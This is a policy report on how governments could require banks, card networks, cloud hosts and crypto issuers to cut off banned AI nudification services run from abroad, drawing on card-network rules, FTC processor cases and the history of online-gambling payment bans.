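# Legal duties on payment and cloud companies to block prohibited AI services offered from abroad

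## Why the law turns to payment and cloud companies when a provider is abroad

Governments usually enforce a ban on an online service against the company that runs it. This works poorly against an offshore provider, which has no staff, assets or legal presence in the country whose residents it serves. Some governments have responded by placing duties on intermediaries, which are companies that carry, host, sell or collect payment for someone else's service. For example, a bank may have to refuse card payments to an unlicensed casino abroad, and an internet provider may have to block a particular site. The same approach could apply to a prohibited AI service, one that nobody may lawfully offer to people in a given country.

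Few AI services are prohibited today. The main example is nudification services, which use AI to turn a photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, an EU ban on these services and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU's AI Act had already banned a short list of other practices, such as social scoring. Minnesota also has a law against nudification tools. Elon Musk is challenging that law, and Techdirt reported in September 2026 that a court had ruled against him.

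### Why a fine or a court order stops at the border

The EU's AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley notes. But international lawyers distinguish the power to make rules about conduct abroad from the power to enforce them there. For example, a French bailiff cannot seize computers from a company's office in the Caribbean, even if the EU has forbidden that company to sell to people in France.

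The nudification service ClothOff is a good illustration. It had more than 3 million users in November 2024, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ lawsuit highlights risks for minors of AI-generated Images*, and it charges for extras such as pornographic poses. In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the company behind it in federal court, alleging that a classmate had used ClothOff to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a nude. That company has its registration in the British Virgin Islands. The two people she accuses of running it live in Minsk, Belarus. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, judged the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle to the case, because it makes them hard to serve with court papers and harder still to hold to account. (ClothOff says that it blocks attempts to make images of minors or of people who have not consented.)

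A lawsuit or a fine against a provider abroad can fail at several steps. Somebody must find the defendant and deliver the papers. A court at home must then give judgment, a court in the defendant's country must agree to recognise that judgment, and there must be assets in that country to seize. Even well-known companies can stall the process at the first step. Australia's online-safety regulator was still trying to serve court papers on the messaging company Telegram in August 2026. *Telegram lawsuit held up by Australian regulator's difficulties serving platform* (Sinha, 2026) reported that the regulator had until 4 September to ask the court for permission to serve them some other way.

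The best figures on fines come from Britain, where the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act against services anywhere in the world that have British users. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that if a company has British assets, the regulator asks a court to confirm the debt and can then send in bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom may need foreign police forces and private specialists just to identify a person or an asset to act against, and some providers have chosen to incorporate in places whose company registers ask for little information. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's group director for online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers up to October 2026, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total.

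The percentage probably overstates the problem for regulation in general, because Ofcom started with small, risky, mostly foreign services, and Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more often. An unpaid fine also doesn't always mean defiance. In *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, a March 2026 report for the radio station LBC, Hoddinott and Storey quote Ofcom's enforcement director on one company that had not paid but had started to comply with the rules. They also found that the only provider to have paid anything by then was Itai Tech, which runs the nudification site Undress.cc and paid £55,000. So a foreign nudification company will sometimes pay, at least when the sum is modest.

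Police and prosecutors can sometimes do more than regulators. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains of sites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). But a domain seizure also relies on an intermediary, usually a company within the court's reach that controls the site's address and has to give it up.

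### What an offshore provider still needs

A provider in Minsk or the British Virgin Islands can keep its people and its bank account out of a country's reach, but it is much harder for it to do without other companies. It typically needs:

- card payments, which involve a bank on the customer's side that issued the card and operates under the customer's own law;
- hosting, which for an AI service includes the graphics processors that run the model, often rented from a cloud company;
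- traffic delivery, from the networks that keep copies of a site close to its users and absorb attacks on it, and from the internet providers that connect those users;
- app stores, if it wants to be on phones as an app;
- search and advertising, so that new customers find it. (ClothOff's alleged marketing included an advert on TikTok in November 2023, a copy of which is in the New Jersey court file.)

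Losing some of these supports hurts a provider more than losing others. X, Discord, Google and YouTube have banned ClothOff, and both major app stores have removed it. In January 2026, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*, anyone could still use it on the web or through a Telegram bot. An app store matters less to a company whose product works in a browser. Payment is harder to do without, at least for a business, so much of the legal writing concentrates on it.

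### The gatekeeper argument

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) gave the general argument its standard form. It discusses accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without the right to work. These parties do not commit the main wrong and may gain little from it, but they can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate. Gatekeeper liability penalises them if they fail to do so.

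Kraakman did not think making gatekeepers responsible for preventing misconduct was always a good idea. Jonathan Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) quotes his four tests. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper's private incentives to refuse the wrongdoer must be missing or too weak. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of the wrongdoer's preferences or the alternatives on the market. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, since a company that polices its customers strains its relations with all of them.

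The success of a legal duty depends on whether the company can detect the wrong, whether it can refuse service, and whether the wrongdoer can easily replace it. Refusing is simple for a bank or a cloud company, which can close an account. Detection is harder, because a bank sees a seller's name, an amount and a code for the type of business, and a dishonest seller can misstate the name and the code. Preventing replacement is harder still, because one willing supplier can undo the refusals of all the others. KGUN 9's *Lawsuit* reports an American case over AI-generated pornography in which three women claim that a network of Arizona businesses made sexual images from their social media photos, and that a payment processor knowingly took on the business after numerous mainstream processors had turned it down. If that is true, private incentives led most of the industry to refuse, but the refusals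 made little difference. This seems to be the strongest reason to prefer a legal duty to company policy, since a duty also binds the last willing supplier, provided that the law can reach it.

Kraakman also distinguished roles that a gatekeeper can play, which explain why the same duty may suit one company and not another. A bouncer turns away customers on a simple test, such as a name on a list. A chaperone knows its clients well and watches what they do over time, as an accountant does. A whistleblower reports what it finds to the authorities. Banks make good bouncers, but a cloud company that must work out whether a customer's image model undresses real people is closer to a chaperone. Zittrain doubted that online intermediaries could easily play that role even for a long-established wrong like defamation.

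*The promise of Internet intermediary liability* (2005), by Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley, extended the argument to the internet. They argued that the internet had made intermediaries easier to identify and had made it cheaper for them to monitor customers, while anonymity had made customers harder to pursue. The intermediary was therefore more often the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. They proposed considering three schemes: ordinary liability for damages, takedown on notice, and a "hot list" of parties with whom the intermediary must not deal. They expected payment companies to be particularly effective gatekeepers because there are so few of them that a banned seller has few alternatives. MacCarthy (2010), writing about payment companies, describes the rationale that governments cannot easily find wrongdoers on the internet but intermediaries can, so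 acting through intermediaries is the cheapest way to assert jurisdiction.

Mann and Belzley thought gatekeeping would be weaker wherever people could swap things directly through peer-to-peer networks, and unlikely to help against viruses and hacking, where companies already had commercial reasons to act. A year later, Zittrain worried more about peer-to-peer networks, because the newest file-sharing systems had no central site to sue or shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers. The closest parallel in AI is the open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware, with no seller to pay and no need for a host.

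A more basic objection comes from company law. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is only a supplement. Justifying it requires showing that, combined with direct liability for individuals and firms, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. The objection is weaker for an offshore provider than for, say, a listed company with a dishonest finance director, because direct liability is missing offshore. It still applies, though, because banks already have to check their customers for money laundering, so a new duty would add to existing ones and interact with them. Only evidence about particular markets can settle whether the benefit is worth the cost.

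### Four kinds of pressure

Governments can press an intermediary in different ways, and the important difference between them is who decides that a given customer is banned.

A due-diligence duty requires a company to have reasonable procedures for finding and refusing banned customers, but leaves it to work out who they are. The best-known example is the US law on internet gambling payments. *Gambling and the Law* quotes the regulators' reasoning on whether the government should publish a list of illegal sites, which was that they would have had to interpret federal and state gambling law for every business that might belong on it. A bank seems unlikely to find that task easier than the agencies did. Identifying banned AI services could be harder still. The EU ban covers tools built to make nonconsensual sexual images, and also tools placed on the market without reasonable safety measures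 to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A bank might recognise the first kind from a website, but it has no practical way to judge the safety measures of a general image generator.

Under an order-based duty, an authority or a court decides which provider or account the company must cut off. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to require payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. The company has little to interpret, so a lawful business is less likely to be cut off by mistake. This approach is slower, however. Griffiths told the Lords committee that a court-led process cannot be particularly quick, and asked for orders that would extend to copies of a blocked site without returning to court.

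Liability for helping applies after the fact. A victim or prosecutor argues that the intermediary knew, or should have known, what it was supporting, and a court decides whether it must pay. In the Arizona case, for example, the women are also suing the company that supplied the AI models. A familiar problem is that such liability can reward ignorance. Zittrain describes two early American online services that faced defamation claims over their users' posts. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court believed it could not screen what users posted. Prodigy, which did screen posts, lost in 1995, and the court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling the following year, but companies have the same incentive wherever liability depends on what they know.

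The remaining kind is voluntary agreement under official pressure. Officials ask companies to act, perhaps hinting at legislation or an investigation, and the companies change their own rules. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses Annemarie Bridy's account of payment blockades that arose this way, and notes that American free-speech lawyers use terms such as "proxy censorship" for the practice. This approach is quick and needs no new statute, but a seller who loses its account has no order to appeal against, and outsiders often cannot tell whether officials had any part in the decision.

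### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

When a government says that one of these measures worked, the provider may have stopped serving people in that country, or it may have stayed but sold less. The measure may also have caused displacement, in which buyers or sellers move to another payment method, host or provider and the banned activity continues much as before.

British age checks for pornography show how hard these can be to separate, although the pressure there came from regulation and fines, not a payment cut-off. Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* (2026) describes a site called Fapello that introduced age checks, dropped them, and in January 2026 blocked British visitors altogether. Because a site can lift such a block at any time, Griffiths wants the power to seek orders in advance. Pornhub stayed in the British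 market, and its owner, Aylo, says its traffic has fallen by 77 percent since the law took effect.

That 77 percent drop could mean that people watch less pornography. It could also mean that they moved to sites that ignore the law. Aylo, which has an obvious interest in this explanation, argues that they did, and points out that such sites held seven of the top ten search results for "free porn" in June 2026. Some of the missing visitors may also still be visiting through VPNs, which make British users appear to be somewhere else. VPN use in Britain almost doubled over the same period. One company's traffic figures are not enough to show which explanation is right, and neither is one blocked seller's lost revenue. That requires measuring what the same buyers do elsewhere.

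## How a payment block works and how it is avoided

A card payment to a foreign website involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the seller's bank and the seller. Each has different information about the sale, and this largely determines which of them could enforce a ban.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a man in Dublin pays €10 for credits on a nudification site run from Belarus. He types his card number into the site, which passes the number and the price to its acquiring bank, the bank that receives its card payments. The acquiring bank sends a request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuing bank, the Irish bank that gave him the card. The issuing bank approves or declines, often within seconds. If it approves, it sets the €10 aside, and the money moves to the acquiring bank about a day later.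 McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) traced this sequence in *Priceless* to study how sellers of counterfeit drugs and software collected their money.

Here is roughly what each party can see:

| Party | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Cardholder | The website, the product, and a short seller name on the card statement |
| Issuing bank | The amount, the short seller name, the country, the acquiring bank, and a code for the type of business |
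| Card network | The same details for all the banks it connects, plus complaints about sellers |
| Acquiring bank | The seller's application, owners, declared web addresses and products, sales volume and customer disputes |
| Seller | What it actually sells |

The code, called the merchant category code, is a four-digit number attached to the seller's account. Online gambling is 7995, for example, and adult content is usually 5967. Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* confirms that the network cannot see which specific goods or services a customer buys, so the Irish bank would learn nothing about the photo. The acquiring bank knows much more, but most of it comes from the seller's own application.

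The chain is often longer than this, because many small sellers sign up with a payment facilitator, a company that collects card payments for many businesses through an arrangement with an acquiring bank. The bank may never deal with the seller directly, but the network's rulebook of 2 June 2026 (Mastercard, 2026) still makes it responsible for everything the facilitator and its sellers do.

### Where a block can act

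The issuing bank can decline payments by category code. Because that bank operates under the law of the customer's country, the government there can require this without help from abroad. This method suits gambling, which has its own codes, and the American rule on gambling payments relies partly on them.

No code is specific to prohibited AI services. In *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*, an article for a company that monitors sellers for the payment industry, Feebeck (2026) reports that Visa now requires code 5967 for adult content, including AI-generated content. Lawful pornography has the same code, so if the Irish bank declined everything under 5967, it would block payments to a lawful industry and still miss a nudification service whose bank had classed it as a photo editor. An issuing bank could instead refuse payments to one seller account, because each account has its own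 identifier, but this works only until the seller opens another.

The acquiring bank can close the seller's account, which ends card sales through that account in every country. It is also the best informed to decide whether to do so, but it is often abroad too. Krebs on Security (2012), a news site that covered the McCoy study, reported that 12 banks handled most of the researchers' purchases, in countries such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and Mauritius. An EU ban does not bind a bank in Mauritius, but that bank has a contract with Visa, so a complaint to Visa can reach it where a European court order could not.

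For an ordinary bank transfer, the customer's bank can compare the destination account number with a list of banned accounts. Transfers usually carry no category code, so the bank has to rely on the list. This kind of block is exact, needs little judgement from the bank, and suits an order-based duty. But the authority has to find the account first, and the list goes out of date when the seller opens a new one. Some accounts belong to payment companies that collect for many businesses, and blocking one would stop payments to all of those businesses.

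### From a test purchase to a closed account

A complaint to a card network usually starts with an investigator buying something from the site. The McCoy researchers arranged for the banks that issued their cards to share the full record of each purchase, which identified the acquiring bank, its country and the seller's account. The goods do not have to arrive, because the request to approve the payment reveals the account. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security that the method needs no judge or police officer.

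The investigator then reports the site to the network. Under its *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), Mastercard accepts reports from police and government agencies, trademark owners, industry groups and cardholders. It checks that the site takes its cards and appears to break its rules, then notifies the acquiring bank. The bank must reply within five business days, or two if a government body started the case. It must supply the seller's application, its monthly sales, evidence of how the offending web address relates to the account, and a plan to fix the problem. Two days is much faster than the court process that Ofcom's Griffiths described to the House of Lords committee.

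Mastercard can then fine the bank $200,000 for each offending seller. If the bank proves that the practice began less than 80 days before the notice, it can pay $2,500 a day instead. Mastercard may also reduce the fine by 75 percent if the bank had an approved monitoring company watching the seller and the activity stopped within two business days. Without a monitoring company, the reduction is 25 percent. A bank that finds the problem and ends it before Mastercard notices may pay nothing. These rules give banks a financial reason to look for banned sellers, which a legal duty to act only on named accounts would not.

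When a bank drops an offending seller, it normally adds the seller to a shared list of terminated businesses, which other banks consult before accepting a new customer. Under Visa's procedure in 2012, a bank that neither contested a complaint nor acted on it faced rising fines. Krebs on Security quotes a Russian-language forum post by the manager of a pharmacy network that paid spammers for customers. The manager wrote that Visa's fines had reached $25,000 for every web domain offering brands such as Viagra, and that banks usually recovered their losses from the sellers. In nearly all the cases that the McCoy researchers followed, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

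### Why losing an account costs more than losing a domain

A seller can replace a lost domain name within minutes for a few dollars. McCoy and colleagues estimated that a seller that loses its bank may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars and spend weeks finding another.

Most of that money is revenue the bank was already holding. Customers can dispute a card payment months after they made it, and if the seller has vanished, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund. Banks that accept risky sellers therefore commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller who takes $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held back at any time. The bank can use this money to pay fines, and a seller accused of a crime may lose all of it.

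Few banks want high-risk sellers as customers, and McCoy and colleagues describe fees of 10 percent or more for them, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary shop. A seller that loses its bank also loses sales while it looks for another, and may lose its marketers too. Savage wrote in the comments on the Krebs article that the top tenth of a pharmacy network's advertisers brought in most of its revenue and would move to a competitor if card payments became unreliable. Some networks kept accounts at several banks, which cost more but let them keep selling when one account was closed.

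These figures describe large businesses in about 2012. A payment facilitator holds back little money from a small AI service that signed up last month, and the service may quickly find another facilitator. The threat is strongest against a provider with steady sales and more to lose.

### What the card rules prohibit

Mastercard's rules prohibit any sale that breaks the law applying to the seller, the cardholder or either of their banks. The EU now bans nudification services, so on a natural reading of the rule, a site that sells one to someone in Dublin breaks the card contract even if the seller's own country has no ban. The same would apply to any other AI service that a country prohibited. A national ban therefore has some force against banks abroad through the card contract, if somebody complains and the network acts.

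The rules also prohibit "patently offensive" material without serious artistic value. Mastercard's June 2025 rulebook gave examples such as images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour and the sexual exploitation of a minor, without mentioning AI. By June 2026 Mastercard had extended the rule to images that are digitally altered or generated by AI, and had added unauthorised synthetic depictions of a real person's likeness to the examples.

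Lawful adult sites must meet further conditions. Under the February 2025 edition of Mastercard's security rules, an acquiring bank must register each online adult site before it processes any payments for it. If users can upload or generate content, the site must require written consent from everyone shown, check the identity and age of uploaders, and review all content before publication. A service that makes nude images from photos of strangers could not honestly meet these conditions.

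Visa prohibits the use of its network to buy content, including computer-generated content, that depicts nonconsensual sexual behaviour or child sexual abuse. Sellers must obey the law in both their own and the buyer's jurisdiction. Visa's guide for acquiring banks (2023) put online adult content in the highest of three risk tiers, alongside gambling, dating and pharmacies. A bank needs separate approval for each of these categories before it can accept sellers in it. Visa began to enforce updated standards for adult sites in late 2025, according to Feebeck, and a seller with the wrong code now risks a penalty for that alone.

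The networks keep some discretion. Mastercard's rules let it prohibit any transaction that it thinks may damage its goodwill, even though the company stated in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it allows all lawful purchases. That statement responded to reports that Mastercard had pushed game stores to restrict adult titles.

### Why blocks leak

Category codes are only useful if they are accurate, and sellers have a reason to use a wrong one once the correct code leads to refusals or extra checks. In 2010, close to 90 percent of the online pharmacy payments that McCoy and colleagues observed had the correct code. In 2011, Visa named the pharmacy codes as high-risk and tightened its rules. Over the last eight months of the study, almost half of the payments had a wrong code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months nearly 70 percent did.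 An issuing bank that declined pharmacy codes at that point would have missed most illegal pharmacies but still blocked pharmacies that used the correct code, including lawful ones.

A banned seller that cannot get its own account may turn to transaction laundering, in which its payments pass through an account opened for another business. Sometimes the other business or its sales agent rents out access, and sometimes the account belongs to a shell company set up for the purpose. The researchers found a software counterfeiter whose payments went through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. An issuing bank would have seen a car rental, so a block by category code could not have caught these payments.

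A test purchase still reveals an account used for laundering, and the mismatch between the website and the account is itself a breach. When sellers of counterfeits used accounts in their own names, only the brand owner could complain, and two software networks kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products. Reporting a mismatch, such as a car rental agency's account being used to sell software, does not require owning a trademark.

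The networks have also required acquiring banks to check sellers more closely. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* describes Mastercard rules that took full effect on 24 July 2026. Banks must scan a new seller's website for signs of laundering before its first payment, and must investigate certain warning signs within 72 hours. Corepay's *Mastercard’s New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026* adds that a seller found to be running a scam must lose Mastercard payments immediately. Both sources are payments companies with services to sell. The rules target fraud, but checks for laundering could also expose a banned AI service that used another company's account. Visa reports that cases where acquiring banks corrected or terminated sellers that broke its rules increased fivefold between 2020 and 2024. The increase could reflect better detection, more offending,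 or both.

Sellers also try to recognise and refuse test buyers, for instance by telephoning new customers or asking for identity documents. These checks put off real customers too. After one pharmacy network began asking for photo identification, one of its advertisers estimated that only about 10 percent of orders were being completed. A block that leads sellers to take such precautions can therefore reduce sales even if no account closes.

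Customers can also avoid a block by loading money into a digital wallet by card and then spending it with a seller the issuing bank cannot identify. Mastercard requires many wallets to pass on the seller's name and the code that best fits the seller's business. It also bars wallets from using a general funding code for money that can be spent on gambling, adult content or cryptocurrency. These rules do not cover a foreign wallet that the customer funds by bank transfer, and the customer's bank then has a record only of a payment to the wallet company.

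### Where cryptocurrency fits

A customer paying in cryptocurrency first buys it from an exchange, a company that sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and then sends it to the seller. The bank sees only the payment to the exchange. Mastercard requires category code 6051 for cryptocurrency purchases and obliges issuing banks to monitor the risk from them. Visa's manual of category codes (Visa, 2025) includes changes meant to make such purchases more visible. A bank can therefore stop its customers from buying cryptocurrency by card, but it cannot tell which purchases will be used to pay a prohibited AI service.

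The remaining place to block a cryptocurrency payment is the exchange. Licensed exchanges in the US and the EU have to verify their customers' identities, and they can see the address a withdrawal goes to. The US sanctions authorities have listed cryptocurrency addresses since 2018, and American companies must not deal with them. A government could list the addresses of a banned AI service in the same way and require exchanges to refuse transfers to them. The list would go out of date even faster than a list of bank accounts, because creating a new address costs almost nothing. Exchanges also lose control of coins once the customer moves them to a private wallet.

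Stablecoins are tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze tokens held at a particular address, and have done so at the request of law enforcement. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025 set to take effect no later than January 2027, requires licensed issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions and to comply with lawful orders. A freeze can reach money that the seller has already received, so it is more like the loss of held-back card revenue than a declined payment. However, someone has to identify the address before the seller exchanges the tokens for something else. Bitcoin has no issuer that could be ordered to freeze it.

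But a seller who switches payment methods needs buyers who are willing to switch too. The counterfeit software sellers in the McCoy study tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success. Savage wrote in 2012 that 96 percent of one large pharmacy network's revenue came through the main card companies, and that networks that lost card payments saw sales fall by roughly a factor of ten. Savage expected exceptions for frightened buyers, such as ransomware victims, and very determined ones, such as some opioid buyers. The drop would probably be smaller today because cryptocurrency is far more familiar, and for a banned AI service it would also depend on how determined the customers are.

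### Processors that serve foreign fraud

Some payment companies knowingly keep banned sellers as customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has brought cases against payment processors for more than two decades. It now openly uses these cases as a substitute for pursuing sellers abroad. Ferguson and Meador (2026) write in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* that civil lawsuits do little to deter scammers thousands of miles away, but that the agency can act against the companies that give them access to American cards.

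Nuvei, a Canadian payment company, agreed in September 2026 to pay $4.85 million. The FTC alleged that Nuvei had processed more than $30 million between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, an offshore tech-support scam, and had supplied accounts through its own acquiring bank in Cyprus. According to the complaint, Nuvei kept processing the payments and helped Reimage avoid detection even though its own staff had described the business as "very bad". The proposed order bans Nuvei from serving tech-support sellers that use telemarketing or pop-up warnings, and requires it to screen and monitor its other clients.

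The settlement equals about 16 percent of the payments that Nuvei allegedly processed for Reimage. If Nuvei charged about the 10 percent that McCoy and colleagues describe for risky sellers, the settlement exceeds what it earned from Reimage, though the complaint also covers other clients. The FTC could reach Nuvei, the Cypriot bank's owner, because Nuvei has an American subsidiary. A processor with no business in the United States would be much harder to reach, for the same reasons that the scammer is hard to reach.

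In a similar case, Paddle, a European company that sells software on behalf of its makers, agreed to pay $5 million and stop serving tech-support telemarketers, according to the FTC (2025). Paddle replied that the case concerned two of its more than 6,000 clients, both taken on over five years earlier (PYMNTS, *Paddle to Pay $5 Million to Settle FTC Allegations*). The scam's operators had paid $26 million in 2024, so direct action against foreign sellers sometimes works.

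The Nuvei case also clarified what a processor must know before it is liable. Ferguson and Meador reject strict liability, which would make even careful processors answer for every fraudulent client, because they argue that processors would respond by refusing small and new businesses. The FTC must instead show that the processor knew, should have known, or deliberately avoided knowing that a client was breaking the law. The FTC will also treat a processor as knowing whatever it would have learned from the checks that the card networks require. This partly solves the problem that the Prodigy ruling created, since a processor gains nothing by not looking, and it gives the networks' private rules some legal weight.

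These cases would be hard to apply to prohibited AI services. The FTC's theory depends on substantial injury to consumers, and in the tech-support cases the injured people are the ones who paid. Many of them dispute the charge, so the processor can tell from a high dispute rate that something is wrong. Someone who buys a fake nude of a classmate gets what he paid for and has no reason to complain to his bank, and the classmate he harms has no card payment to dispute. A processor could therefore serve a nudification site for years with a low dispute rate, and it would have to learn about the site from a test purchase, a monitoring company or a report from the victim.

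## Gambling laws that oblige banks to block payments

Governments have made banks block gambling payments for more than fifteen years, so gambling offers the longest record of how such duties work. A 2006 US law requires payment companies to carry out due diligence. Norway banned payments to unlicensed gambling companies in 2010, and its regulator sends banks the account numbers they must refuse. Many of the gambling companies affected are licensed in another country, such as Malta, just as a company might lawfully sell an AI service from a country that has not banned it.

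### The American rule

Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act in autumn 2006, as a late addition to a bill on port security. The Act makes it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept a card payment, bank transfer or cheque for an unlawful online bet. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation (Doyle and Yeh, 2009, *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act and Its Implementing Regulations*). People who place bets commit no crime under the Act, and neither do banks, because its definition of a gambling business excludes companies that only move the money.

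A separate regulation, the Federal Reserve and Treasury Department's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008), sets out the duties of banks. It covers card networks, wire transfers, cheques, money transmitters such as PayPal, and the clearing system that American banks use for direct debits. Companies in these systems must have written procedures reasonably designed to stop unlawful gambling payments. Failing to stop a single payment is not automatically a breach. The rule covers only money going to the gambling business, so a bank may still pass winnings to a customer.

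Card companies can comply by blocking payments coded as gambling. For other payments, the two agencies concluded that a bank in the middle of a transfer cannot tell what the money is for, so they exempted almost everyone except the bank or processor whose customer is the gambling business.

When a company that runs online card tournaments asks a bank in Ohio for an account, the bank first judges how likely the company is to run an internet gambling business. Unless the risk is minimal, the bank asks the company to certify that it doesn't run one. A company that does offer gambling must provide a licence or a reasoned legal opinion that its business is lawful, and have an outside party certify that its systems check customers' ages and locations. The bank mainly collects these documents, so the gambling company must prove that its business is legal.

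The checks that American banks make on account applicants work for a company that wants an American account, but an operator in Costa Rica with a bank in Cyprus never goes through them. Rose (2008), a gambling-law specialist with clients in the industry, made this objection to the draft rule in *Implementation of the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act*. Rose also doubted that American banks would learn much by asking their foreign counterparts what a payment was for.

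### Why the regulators would not publish a list

Banks wanted the government to list the illegal operators. About 40 of the roughly 225 people and organisations that commented on the draft discussed a list, and about 35 of those 40 supported one. The agencies refused, partly because they would have had to interpret other authorities' gambling laws. They also pointed out that payments often do not carry the operator's listed name, that some payment systems ignore the payee's name, and that operators can change their payment details quickly. In addition, the Act already let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to have an illegal site taken down, which would stop all of its business at once.

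The practical objections apply to any list, including Norway's, but the legal objection is more specific to the United States. The Act does not itself define unlawful gambling. It covers any online bet that breaks an existing federal or state law, and state laws differ. Rose, who lives in California, could lawfully bet online on a horse race with a Californian bookmaker, but not from Utah. The card company usually doesn't know which state the customer is in.

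Poker caused the most argument. About 50 commenters, mostly players and gambling companies, wanted the rule to exclude it as a game of skill. The agencies declined to classify it, but pointed out that Congress had written "predominantly subject to chance" for lotteries and only "subject to chance" for games, so poker could count as gambling even if skill matters more than luck. In September 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the Act was unconstitutionally vague, saying that any vagueness came from the underlying state laws. The ruling upheld the Act but did not make it easier for banks to decide which payments to block.

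A bank that cannot tell lawful gambling payments from unlawful ones can refuse both. Some payment companies told the agencies that they already did this, because lawful gambling was not profitable enough to justify the risk, and the agencies believed they had no power to make them stop. An AI ban that applied only to image generators without reasonable safety measures would give banks the same reason to refuse payments to all image generators.

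### Who left the American market, and when

Within days of the vote, publicly traded gambling companies announced that they would stop taking bets from Americans, their largest group of customers. They lost more than $7 billion in value on the London Stock Exchange, according to Walters in *On Second Thought…*. Most privately owned operators stayed in the American market, and some reorganised so that their American executives had no role in the gambling business.

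The payment rule cannot have caused the listed companies to leave the US market, because they left more than three and a half years before most firms had to comply with it. The agencies first set the compliance date for December 2009, but the Federal Reserve and Treasury Department's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2009) postponed it. Most firms then had until 1 June 2010, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Regulation GG-Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling*. More likely, the companies' directors feared prosecution and their shareholders feared for the share price.

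Rose gives even the Act only part of the credit, arguing that pressure from the Justice Department had already scared card companies into refusing gambling payments and search engines into dropping gambling adverts. Walters, a lawyer writing soon after the vote, agrees that card companies had been refusing such payments for several years. The department also pursued Neteller, a digital wallet that reportedly handled more than $10 billion between American gamblers and offshore sites from 1999 to 2007. Neteller left the market, paid $136 million in penalties and returned $96 million to its customers. PartyGaming, one of the companies that had left, paid $105 million in 2009 over its business with Americans before the Act.

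For AI, the difference between listed and private companies probably matters more than the payment rule. A large AI company with investors, American staff and a reputation to protect would resemble PartyGaming, and a ban alone might be enough to make it withdraw. ClothOff looks much more like the private operators. Rose argued that the departure of the better-known companies made it harder for players to find trustworthy sites and created openings for unscrupulous ones. Some of Rose's clients were still taking American bets, which is a reason for caution, but the argument is plausible.

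In the best-known prosecution, federal prosecutors in New York charged eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, the biggest poker sites still serving Americans, and seized the sites' domain names. This happened on 15 April 2011, which poker players call Black Friday. The charges included breaches of the 2006 Act, bank fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors alleged that the sites had disguised deposits as purchases of jewellery, golf balls and other goods from invented online shops, and had later used fees and investments to persuade a few small banks to process the payments. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing.

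Payment controls had evidently not kept these sites out of the market, but operators had to deceive banks to get around them, which gave prosecutors a more serious charge than accepting bets. A payment ban on an AI service could have the same side effect. This would help only if authorities could eventually reach the people responsible or their money.

### How much Americans still bet offshore

Nobody knows how large the offshore gambling market is, because the operators do not publish accounts. The available estimates come from groups with an interest in how large it appears.

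A common mistake is to compare stakes with revenue. Stakes are everything customers bet, including winnings that they bet again, while revenue is what the operator keeps after paying winners. For illegal sports betting, the American Gaming Association (AGA), the trade group for legal casinos, estimated stakes of about $84 billion and revenue of only $5 billion. This table therefore uses revenue only:

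| What the estimate covers | Who paid for it | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated online gambling, 2025 | Campaign for Fairer Gambling | $97.4 billion |
| Illegal and unregulated gambling, online and offline, including gambling machines, August 2025 | AGA | $53.9 billion |
| Illegal sports betting only, year to mid-2025 | AGA | $5 billion |

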